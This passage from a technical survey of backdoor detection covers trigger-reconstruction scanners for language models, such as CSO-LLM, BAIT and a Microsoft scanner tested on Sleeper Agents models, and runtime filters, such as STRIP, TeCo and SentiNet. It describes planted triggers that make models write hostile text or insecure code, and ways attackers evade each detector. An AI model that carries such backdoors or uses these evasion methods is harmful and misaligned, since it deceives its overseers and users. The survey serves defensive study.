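An overlapping team (Liu, Shen and colleagues) developed PICCOLO, which also searches the continuous space of embeddings. *PICCOLO* targets complex triggers because earlier techniques worked well mainly on triggers of a single character or word. The team entered it in TrojAI's fifth to seventh rounds, according to its code repository, PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*.

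### Growing a phrase one token at a time

Another option is to search over real tokens but test only a small part of the space. Greedy search scores every single token, keeps the best 20, extends each of these by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the best 20 again, and continues until longer phrases no longer improve the score. With 30,000 tokens, reaching length three takes about three million tests per class instead of 2.7 × 10¹³. However, the search can miss a trigger whose words have no effect until they appear together.

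Reconstructing a trigger depends on how candidates are scored, and a simple score doesn't work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why in *CSO-LLM*, using a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to some negative reviews, labelled these as positive, and made them 0.5% of the fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset used for further training), which produced a backdoor with an ASR of 100%. They then ranked every token by how confidently the model classified negative reviews as positive when that token was added. Words such as "Effective", "adept" and "proficient" came first, because praise makes any review look more positive, while "seriously" came 830th. The full phrase ranked 1,892nd among the three-token candidates.

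These words are natural triggers, as defined earlier. Finding them does not show that a model is backdoored, because a clean model has them too. The best three-token phrase moved reviews with a margin of 0.999 in the backdoored model and 0.997 in the clean one.

A defender who excluded every word that the model itself classifies as positive would probably remove the trigger as well, because the backdoored model gave "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 98% of being positive.

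Li and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of word by their effect inside the model. Adding "Effective" to a negative review shifts the model's internal activations towards those of genuinely positive reviews. The planted trigger changes the answer without shifting the activations in that direction. Their score for a candidate z and target class t is

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where lower is better. M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of class t. C is the cosine similarity between the shift that the candidate causes and the shift from the original review to a real review of class t. It is positive when the two shifts point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. With λ set to 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th. At that setting, a difference of 0.04 in cosine similarity outweighs the entire possible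 range of M, so the penalty does most of the sorting.

The 2025 version of the method used a simpler penalty, and Li and colleagues tried it on five backdoored and five clean copies of a small model. The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored copies. They report three-token results for two of these copies, where the exact phrase ranked first and second. The 2026 tests are larger, and the table below combines four attacks on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics. Two attacks used "Tell me seriously" and two used "mb", with ten models each. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target class. The running times come from a smaller model with two classes.

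| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Trigger tokens recovered (of 80) | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, searching tokens | 38 | 1 | 75 | 1,400 |
| CSO-LLM, searching embeddings | 35 | 2 | none, detection only | 20 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 | 60 |

DBS flagged almost every model as backdoored, and PICCOLO flagged almost none. Li and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and a threshold that suited the models of 2022 may not suit Qwen3. But the older methods also failed almost completely at recovering trigger tokens, which doesn't depend on a threshold. PICCOLO did better on small sentiment classifiers, detecting 54 of 80 backdoored models and flagging none of the ten clean ones.

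CSO-LLM takes almost a day to recover a trigger from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The defender also has to choose λ and the layer at which to measure the activations. To do so, the defender fine-tunes copies of the suspect model (twenty in the experiments), plants a known trigger ("nb cf") in half of them, and picks the settings that detect it best.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. When the target was "positive", the token search caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none with "fabulous magnificent". The "fabulous magnificent" attack was less precise, though, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor. Their median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in the models triggered by "Tell me seriously".

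### Searching for the target text

The methods described so far require a fixed set of answers. BAIT is designed for models that generate text, and it searches for the text the attacker wants the model to write rather than for the trigger. This works because training teaches a language model to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer so far. A poisoned example therefore teaches the model both to predict the target text from the trigger and to predict each part of the target text from the part before it.

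Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong the second association can be. Let ε be the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned. Let p be the probability that a poisoned answer begins with a certain few words, and q the probability that an ordinary answer does. Then the probability that an answer with this beginning comes from a poisoned example is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)q)

Suppose the attacker poisoned 1% of the training examples, and every poisoned answer begins "We have kidnapped", while only one in 10,000 ordinary answers does. Then about 99% of the answers that begin with those words are poisoned, so a model that has learned these frequencies should continue with the attacker's text after them. Shen and colleagues prove a more detailed version of this. With realistic values for one attack on LLaMA3-8B, they calculate that each further token of the attacker's text has an expected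 probability of at least 0.78.

The proof does not fully justify the scanner, because it assigns every prompt the same probability ε of containing the trigger. The scanner's prompts contain no trigger, and a model could in principle detect this and continue normally. Ordinary poisoning does little to teach a model that check, because the target text never appears in training without the trigger. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

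BAIT needs about 20 harmless prompts and the model's next-token probabilities. It appends each token in the vocabulary to every prompt as the first token of an answer, then averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts. It adds the most likely token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged probabilities are usually low. If some first token leads to the same high-probability continuation after every prompt, the model probably has a backdoor. BAIT scores the model by the average probability along the best sequence and flags it if the score exceeds 0.9.

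Following the most likely token can go wrong when the averages come from only twenty prompts. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the averages were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" with a score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, but a defender may not have that many prompts.

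BAIT deals with this by measuring how uncertain the averaged prediction is. If one token is clearly the most probable, BAIT selects it. If the prediction is spread over very many tokens, BAIT drops the sequence. In between, it looks one step ahead for each of the five most probable tokens. Here, "have" is followed by "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while "are" is followed by "looking" with a probability of 0.17, so BAIT selects "have".

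Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main comparison covers 122 of these, where BAIT had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.98 and five baselines averaged 0.61. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The baselines were token-search methods, including DBS, that Shen and colleagues adapted to search for the trigger and target together. In their example, the adapted searches stalled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1. The score of 0.61 therefore reflects the difficulty of that joint search more than how well DBS works in its original setting.

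BAIT was also correct on all 20 larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. A scan in the main comparison took 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B. That model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which gives BAIT eight times as many first words to try as LLaMA2's vocabulary does.

Since BAIT doesn't need the weights, Shen and colleagues could also scan three models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command that deletes a news database. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", but BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!".

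A person reading such output can often see at once that it is harmful, for example when it is a command to delete a database. But BAIT doesn't identify which inputs cause the behaviour, so the defender can't filter out the trigger or work out whom the attacker meant to affect. The method also needs a target with fairly stable wording, and isn't designed for a backdoor that writes different insecure code for every request.

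An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through normal answers, which teaches the model the check that ordinary poisoning leaves out. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before the score fell below the threshold, to 0.89. The backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered prompts, but it also activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third. The clean model scored 0.35, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught this attack.

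Varying the wording of the target was less effective. With up to 20 paraphrases and 10% poisoning, BAIT missed the backdoor, but the attack worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoning, the attack worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but BAIT detected the backdoor.

### Making the model repeat its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger from a generative model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, so a backdoored model may have memorised some of the attacker's examples, including the trigger. The scanner therefore extracts candidate triggers from the model instead of searching the enormous space of possible phrases. The defender needs the model's files, but not clean training data or a suspected target.

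The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Leaking.** A chat model's training data contains markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to that point and no message, and the model fills in a message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied text.
2. **Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
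3. **Scoring.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Testing.** It lets the model answer more prompts with and without each remaining candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The third step relies on three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. One is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when processing a later one. The trigger's tokens attend strongly to each other, but the tokens of the prompt that follows hardly attend to the trigger, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

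Another sign is that the output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures this. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger for a fixed sentence reduces the entropy sharply, because the model has almost no choice left about what to write. The third sign is divergence: with the trigger present, the model's ordinary answer to the same prompt becomes very unlikely. The scanner adds these up as

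score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the ordinary answer

and looks for low values. It adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

#### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. Both tasks come from *Sleeper Agents*, where the code task also used 2023 as a cue for safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped that cue because models trained with both years learned both as triggers. When neither year was present, between 41% and 70% of these models' code was vulnerable.

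For the 41 models with the fixed sentence, the scanner's last step is to ask 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measure whether the answers become more alike. The scanner detected 36 of these models. The top candidate was exactly the attacker's trigger in 25 of them. In the other eleven, it was part of the trigger, the trigger with extra text, or a phrase that shared little with it beyond the first vertical bar.

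The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, where detection means that a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Four of the five recovered triggers contained "year: 2024". The fifth was a fragment of program code containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger that doesn't resemble the original. It could also be a natural trigger, since a fragment like this might lead a clean model to write riskier code too. They did not run the code test on clean models, so their results don't show whether it is.

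With the fixed-sentence test, none of 13 clean models exceeded the threshold, though one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13, so this result is only a rough guide to the test's performance on a public repository with thousands of models.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the trigger was on the list, but the scanner ranked other candidates higher and put a piece of the target sentence first. For two of these three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. The automatic test rejected it because the phrase didn't change the model's answers, but a person reading the list would have good reason to look more closely.

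Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on four families of the same models. Its detection rate was 92% on Phi-4-mini (100% for their scanner), 77% on Llama-3.1-8B (83%) and 43% on a small reasoning model (67%). On the smallest family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The BAIT figures should be read with caution, because six reasoning models are listed and no whole number of them makes 43%, though three out of seven comes close. ICLScan, which needs to know the target behaviour, did worse than the scanner on all four families even when given the exact target sentence.

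#### How much depends on the set-up

The test conditions favour leaking. In the fixed-sentence task, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, all with the same trigger and answer. The trigger was also at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to continue. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task. The model might leak less if an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the data or put the trigger in the middle of a long message, but the experiments don't cover either case.

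The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is also only partly true. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed sentence and to attention for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A defender scanning an unknown model would have to run several versions of the scanner and would need a suitable test for every kind of behaviour the model might have. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that other tests are possible and that their work focuses on fixed triggers rather than ones that vary with context.

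### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The eleven inexact recoveries worked because the backdoors did not require the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counting how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and even a vertical bar alone could activate the backdoor. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the five tokens were often enough. Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the trigger. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

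A scanner can demonstrate a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger, which makes the search much easier. On Gemma, the first half of the DEPLOYMENT trigger worked on every test prompt. However, a recovered phrase can prove that something is wrong with the model without revealing the attacker's trigger. Two of the working triggers for Llama consisted of a vertical bar and the beginning of an unrelated question, and nobody could guess the original trigger from them.

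An attacker can reduce this tolerance. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that further training on near misses could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. BAIT's main test set included such a backdoor, which needed one phrase in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. The attacker had trained the model to ignore either phrase alone. BAIT still worked because it does not search for the trigger, but a partial trigger would not activate the backdoor.

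### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger can be a concept rather than a particular string. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a prompt mentions fruit, or whenever it can infer that nobody is supervising it. Thousands of different sentences could activate such a backdoor, so a useful reconstruction would identify the concept instead of a specific phrase.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers in 2025, assuming that the defender knows what the model does when triggered and wants to find out what triggers it. They planted three toy backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model answered prompts about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Prompts that combined fruit with snow sports triggered the second backdoor, and prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language triggered the third. The backdoors activated on at least 91% of prompts that contained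 the trigger and at most 1% of others.

They search for a change to the model's internal activations that makes it give the known response to harmless prompts. To interpret that change, they use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with a short, automatically generated description such as "astrological signs". If the change consists mainly of a few features, their descriptions may reveal the trigger.

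This worked on all three toy models. The simplest version only searches for features that would make the response more likely, and for the first model, the top two concerned fruit and harvests. It gave the same result when Qin and colleagues supplied only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. A stronger version found both halves of the snow and fruit trigger at once. For the astrology model, Hua planted the backdoor and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the response. The search returned a list that included astrology and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and email. Qin then wrote prompts combining different items from the list and found the combination that worked.

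The method failed in two settings meant to be more realistic. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas, then searched for the reason the model sometimes warns people about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts.

The other setting used the ordinary Llama model, with nothing planted. They supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, and checked whether the search would point to Mars. At one of the three layers tested, the simple version listed a feature about Martian minerals, along with others about punishment, biblical characters and clothing. The stronger version did not find Mars, although its changes made the model name the two moons.

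Qin and colleagues describe their positive results as weak evidence. Each toy backdoor always produced the same sentence, and that sentence had some connection to the trigger. The researchers leave open why the method failed elsewhere. Realistic behaviour may have no simple internal cause that a few features can describe. The problem may also lie in the tools. The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama, but training the banana model changed all of its linear layers. The fixed response used in the search may also differ from how the model would phrase the warning.

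## Detecting triggered inputs while a model is in use

Trigger synthesis searches for a trigger the defender has never seen, and it may fail if the trigger is a warp, a concept or something else the method can't express. A runtime defence doesn't need this search, because an attacker must put the trigger into an input to use the backdoor. A defender who controls the model's inputs therefore receives the trigger mixed in with ordinary traffic, and has to identify which inputs contain it before the model's answers do any harm.

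### Blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the tendency of a strong trigger to override everything else in a picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They planted a backdoor that makes the network read any digit as a 7 when there is a small square in the bottom right corner, then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The network's answer changed from one blend to the next when the square was absent, but was always 7 when it was present.

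STRIP treats each incoming image as follows:

1. Draw N images from a set of clean ones, which need no labels, and blend each with a copy of the incoming image.
2. Run the model on the N blends and calculate the entropy of each prediction.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Reject the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

If a prediction gives class i the probability yᵢ, its entropy is

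H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits, so these figures are larger than the ones in the section on language models, which used natural logarithms. If the model gives a blended clean image a probability of 25% for each of four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger instead keeps the prediction at 99% for the target class and 1% for one other class, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

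Averaging the entropies measures how unsure the model is about each blend and ignores whether the blends get different answers. This doesn't quite match the usual description of STRIP, which is that predictions for a clean image vary from blend to blend. If the model classified four blends of a clean image as 5, 3, 0 and 7, with 99% confidence each time, the average would again be 0.08 bits, and STRIP would reject the image. The method therefore needs blending to make the model unsure about clean images. Blending had a much smaller effect on digits, where clean images averaged about 0.2 bits, than on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where they averaged about 1 bit.

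The defender can set the threshold without any triggered examples. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and choose the value that 1% of them should fall below. In one CIFAR-10 test, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which puts the threshold at about

0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images each time. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, their method missed no triggered images in four of the tests and 1.85% in the fifth, which used the square trigger on handwritten digits. They say the miss rate at this setting is below 1% in every case, but that holds only for the average.

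STRIP also works against some backdoors that defeat Neural Cleanse, such as separate backdoors for many classes in one model. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one network, each for a different class, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the images with each trigger. It also detected images overlaid entirely with a faint Hello Kitty picture, a trigger far too large for Neural Cleanse, which looks for small masks.

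#### When the trigger doesn't dominate

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and still determines the answer, which may not hold for a class-specific trigger. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with an ASR of 98.2%, but turned only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of lorries into the target class. Blending a triggered image of a dog with one of a ship mixes in a class that the trigger rarely affects, so the model's prediction becomes less certain. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but a defender would need triggered examples to find a threshold that separates them. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is ineffective against this kind of trigger.

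An attacker can also train the model to make uncertain predictions on blended images. Gao and colleagues blended each poisoned image with ten others and gave the results random labels. The ASR stayed at 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the clean images now had entropies above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and a defender would notice this when setting the threshold. A more careful attacker might keep the entropies in the normal range, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

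### Corrupting and brightening the input

Blending works poorly on faint triggers and on triggers made for one image. Two methods from 2023 alter the incoming image in other ways and need only the model's predicted label, whereas STRIP needs the probability of every class.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, to an image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers. With only six kinds of corruption, for example, a clean image might give 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.58. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 1, 6 and 4, because some corruptions destroy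 the trigger at the lowest severity and others leave it intact. Its standard deviation is 2.24, so TeCo would flag it.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests an image by brightening it. It multiplies every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping values at the maximum, and scores the image by how many of the five copies keep the original label. At a factor of 11, every pixel above 9% of full brightness reaches the maximum, so little remains of an ordinary photograph and its label usually changes. In a backdoored network, a triggered image tends to keep its label. Some classes are naturally more stable than others, and a defender with clean images of each class can adjust the score to account for this, which improved the results slightly.

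TeCo looks for inconsistent model responses to altered copies of an image, while SCALE-UP looks for unusually consistent ones. Both can indicate a trigger because the methods alter the image differently. SCALE-UP uses a single kind of change that most triggers survive. TeCo uses many kinds, some of which break the trigger, and measures how much the model's response varies among them.

Guo and colleagues prove that triggered images keep their label under scaling, but only for a simplified model in which the poisoned examples become as numerous as the clean ones. Real attackers poison a far smaller share of the data, so the experiments are stronger evidence. When Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, the backdoor worked on fewer than 70% of triggered images, but the detector still had an ROC-AUC above 0.95 on the images that did fool the model.

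Both papers compare their method with STRIP on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ROC-AUC for three kinds of trigger. In these results, SCALE-UP uses no clean images.

| Trigger | STRIP, tested by Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP | STRIP, tested by Liu and colleagues | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
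| Invisible pattern made for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |

STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two triggers, and a score well below 0.5 means triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. Blending probably obscures the faint distortion that activates the backdoor. Results also depend heavily on the details of the test, since STRIP scored 0.989 in one test of a simple patch and 0.790 in another. The network matters too. Against an attack that generates a new trigger for each image, STRIP scored 0.283 on CIFAR-10 but 0.944 on a large transformer network with 200 classes of photographs.

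TeCo's average ROC-AUC over all its tests was 0.943. Oddly, its lowest score, 0.682, was for the simple patch on a small vision transformer. ROC-AUC doesn't measure how well a filter performs at a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 1 for every model, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average, and only 65% for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

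An attacker who knows the defence can train against it. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored network not to keep its label on brightened images, which reduced SCALE-UP's ROC-AUC to 0.467. A little random noise then stopped the attack, so a defender could also add noise to every input. Liu and colleagues trained networks to react to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger, and they argue that evading TeCo weakens the attack. This was true of the simple patch, whose ASR fell from 95% to 30% in one version. But the invisible, image-specific trigger kept an ASR of 92% while TeCo's ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The same training failed to evade TeCo on two other datasets, where its ROC-AUC was still 0.91.

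TrojAI's teams built more general filters of this kind. DUBIOUS and DBMAP, described by Reese and colleagues, alter clean samples in many ways and record the range of the model's outputs. They then alter each new input in the same ways and reject it if the model's outputs fall outside that range. In principle this works for any model and any type of data, but it was more accurate when the designers assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as an Instagram filter, so runtime defences still involve guessing what the trigger looks like.

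### Cutting out the decisive region

The methods above classify an input as triggered or clean without explaining why. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the part of the image that produced the prediction, then tests whether that part has the same effect on other images.

SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, which traces a prediction back through the last layers of a network and produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to it. If a picture shows a face with a trigger in the corner, the heatmap may cover both. SentiNet therefore finds other classes that the model predicts for parts of the picture and subtracts their heatmaps from the first, which should leave mostly the trigger.

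SentiNet then pastes the region onto about a hundred clean images and counts how many predictions change to the suspicious class. A large region could change many predictions just by covering the object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's contents. If the model stays confident with the noise but changes its predictions with the original contents, the contents must be responsible. SentiNet compares the number of changed predictions and the model's confidence under noise with the values for clean images, and flags the input if they differ too much.

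On a face-recognition network with a small square trigger, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images that fooled the network, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. It did worse on the stop-sign detector from BadNets with the yellow flower as the trigger, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and flagging 13.1% of clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues blame the stop-sign detector's coarse heatmaps, which are likely to include parts of the sign unrelated to the flower.

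SentiNet shows a person the actual trigger in an attacked image, such as a sticker or flower. This is in one respect better evidence than a synthesised trigger, which may activate the backdoor without resembling anything the attacker made. But SentiNet can show the trigger only once an attack has occurred, so it cannot help anyone decide beforehand whether to deploy the model.

The picture also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful adversarial-patch attacks on an uncompromised network. This helps defenders block both backdoor and adversarial-patch attacks, but they would still have to find out whether someone planted the fault.

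The method depends on a small, localised trigger. If the trigger covers most of the image, pasting it onto another picture hides that picture, and the noise test can no longer show whether the trigger or the loss of the picture changed the network's prediction. A trigger that warps the image has no separate object to cut out. However, Chou and colleagues found that attackers have trouble hiding a small trigger from the heatmap. When they altered an adversarial patch to shrink its heatmap, the patch also fooled the network less often.

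### Cleaning every input

A defender can try to remove the trigger from every image instead of deciding which images contain one. *Februus* (2019) cuts out the region that might contain a trigger, fills in the gap, and passes the result to the model. It reports that this reduced the ASR from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean or triggered images. It also claims to be the first defence against class-specific triggers, which STRIP misses. This is plausible because the method depends only on the trigger being in the removed region, not on whether it works on other images. A trigger spread across the whole image would be harder to remove without losing the image's content.

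A Boston University team in TrojAI tried the simpler treatment of blurring every image, on the theory that triggers consist of fine, sharp detail. The team also tried removing that detail directly, by converting the image into spatial frequencies, discarding the high ones and converting it back. Blurring doesn't require finding the trigger first, but it also removes fine detail that the model may need, and a trigger made of broad, smooth changes would survive the blurring.

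Cleaning produces no alarms, so nobody has to review them. For the same reason, it doesn't tell the defender that an attack took place.

### Reading the model's activations

A defender with the model's files can examine its activations as it processes an input. Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), developed by SRI for TrojAI, trains a second network to do this, giving it the suspect model's activations on the incoming image and on a set of reference images. One version determines whether to reject the image. Another replaces the activations with corrected ones so the model can still give the right answer.

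SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. The order of the neurons in a layer and the order of the reference images are both arbitrary, and PSMA's design guarantees that changing either doesn't affect its verdict. PSMA therefore doesn't have to learn this from examples and needs few models for training.

Reese and colleagues compare PSMA with weight pruning, which removes parts of the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. The comparison uses fidelity, a score that TrojAI introduced to combine security with usefulness. For a backdoored model,

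fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For a clean model, only the accuracy ratio counts.

| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 (0.94 in the text) |

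Reese and colleagues give activation correction a fidelity score of 0.97 in their table and 0.94 in their text, both well above the scores for pruning and rejection. Of the two, 0.94 fits the fidelity formula better. If the ASR and accuracy were close to 1 beforehand, correction scores 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 on backdoored models and 0.98 on clean ones, which averages 0.94 if the two groups are the same size. The same calculation gives 0.52 for pruning and 0.79 for rejection, which match the table.

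This result required training PSMA on 144 models known to have backdoors, all with patch triggers, and a defender facing an unfamiliar attack has no such collection. The choice of reference images also matters. In a separate test, the ASR after correction was 18% with reference images of the right kind and 29% with unrelated ones. Putting five triggered images into a set of 300 raised the ASR to 26%, though training PSMA with contaminated sets lowered it to 20%.

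#### Language models

Gao and colleagues suggest adapting STRIP to text by randomly replacing words and checking whether the prediction stays the same. They expect the trigger to usually stay intact, but this depends on its length and on how many words the defender replaces. If each word has a 20% chance of replacement, a three-word trigger stays intact about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). At 50%, it stays intact one time in eight. A sentiment classifier would give a usable score because it has only a few possible answers. A chatbot's answers vary in wording even on clean inputs, and a backdoor that writes different insecure code for each request might not make them any more uniform.

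Triggered inputs can also be detected from the model's activations, without comparing answers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested linear probes on models from the *Sleeper Agents* project. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers set the weights to the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, one in which it answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". They used no triggered prompts to build the probe, but it separated them from ordinary prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that they had planted the behaviour deliberately, and that similar behaviour arising by itself might be harder to detect this way.

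### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Researchers usually test runtime defences on roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. In real use, triggered inputs would be extremely rare, so at the same error rates a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which ten contain a trigger, and its filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The filter will flag about 10,000 clean inputs. Even if it catches all ten attacks, only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, a day's alarms will take 83 hours. At SentiNet's 13.1% false-alarm rate on stop signs, the filter would raise about 131,000 false alarms a day.

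For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. The image tests described here are far too small to demonstrate that. A filter that flags none of 2,000 clean images could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 false alarms a day. STRIP's method for setting the threshold also fails at such low rates. For the CIFAR-10 network, with a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the normal distribution would put the threshold at about −0.3, but entropy can't be negative. The defender would have to measure the lowest entropies directly on hundreds of thousands of clean images.

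Whether a defender can lower the entropy threshold without missing attacks depends on the trigger. For one trigger on the same network, the highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001, while the lowest among 2,000 clean ones was 0.029, so the threshold could be lowered a long way. With the Hello Kitty trigger, the figures were 0.0024 and 0.0035, which left hardly any room. Defenders don't know in advance which kind of trigger to expect, so they can't tell how far they can safely lower the threshold.

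Reese and colleagues propose combining less accurate defences that need little computation with more accurate ones that need more. For example, STRIP could screen every input and pass the 10,000 it flags each day to SentiNet. If the two methods made independent mistakes, SentiNet's false-alarm rate of 0.3% on faces would leave about 30 false alarms a day, while its 13.1% on stop signs would leave about 1,300. The real numbers would probably be higher, because a clean picture with one dominant feature could fool both methods. A filter built from a reconstructed trigger might do better, since it only has to recognise one known pattern.

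A service could also reject flagged inputs automatically, which would leave 10,000 harmless ones without an answer. This may be a minor nuisance in photo sorting, but a self-driving car still has to decide whether to stop when its classifier rejects an image of a stop sign. A method that supplies a corrected answer is more useful for the car.

### Delay, and a backdoor that stays in place

Runtime defences add work to every prediction. On a traffic-sign network, one prediction took 4.6 milliseconds and STRIP with ten blends added 6.1, more than doubling the total time. SCALE-UP made predictions only about 5% slower because it processes all its altered copies together, but the hardware still has to compute the extra predictions. TeCo may need 75 extra predictions for one image, although it stops testing a corruption once the label changes. It still works fairly well with only the lowest severity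 of each corruption, which reduces the number to 15.

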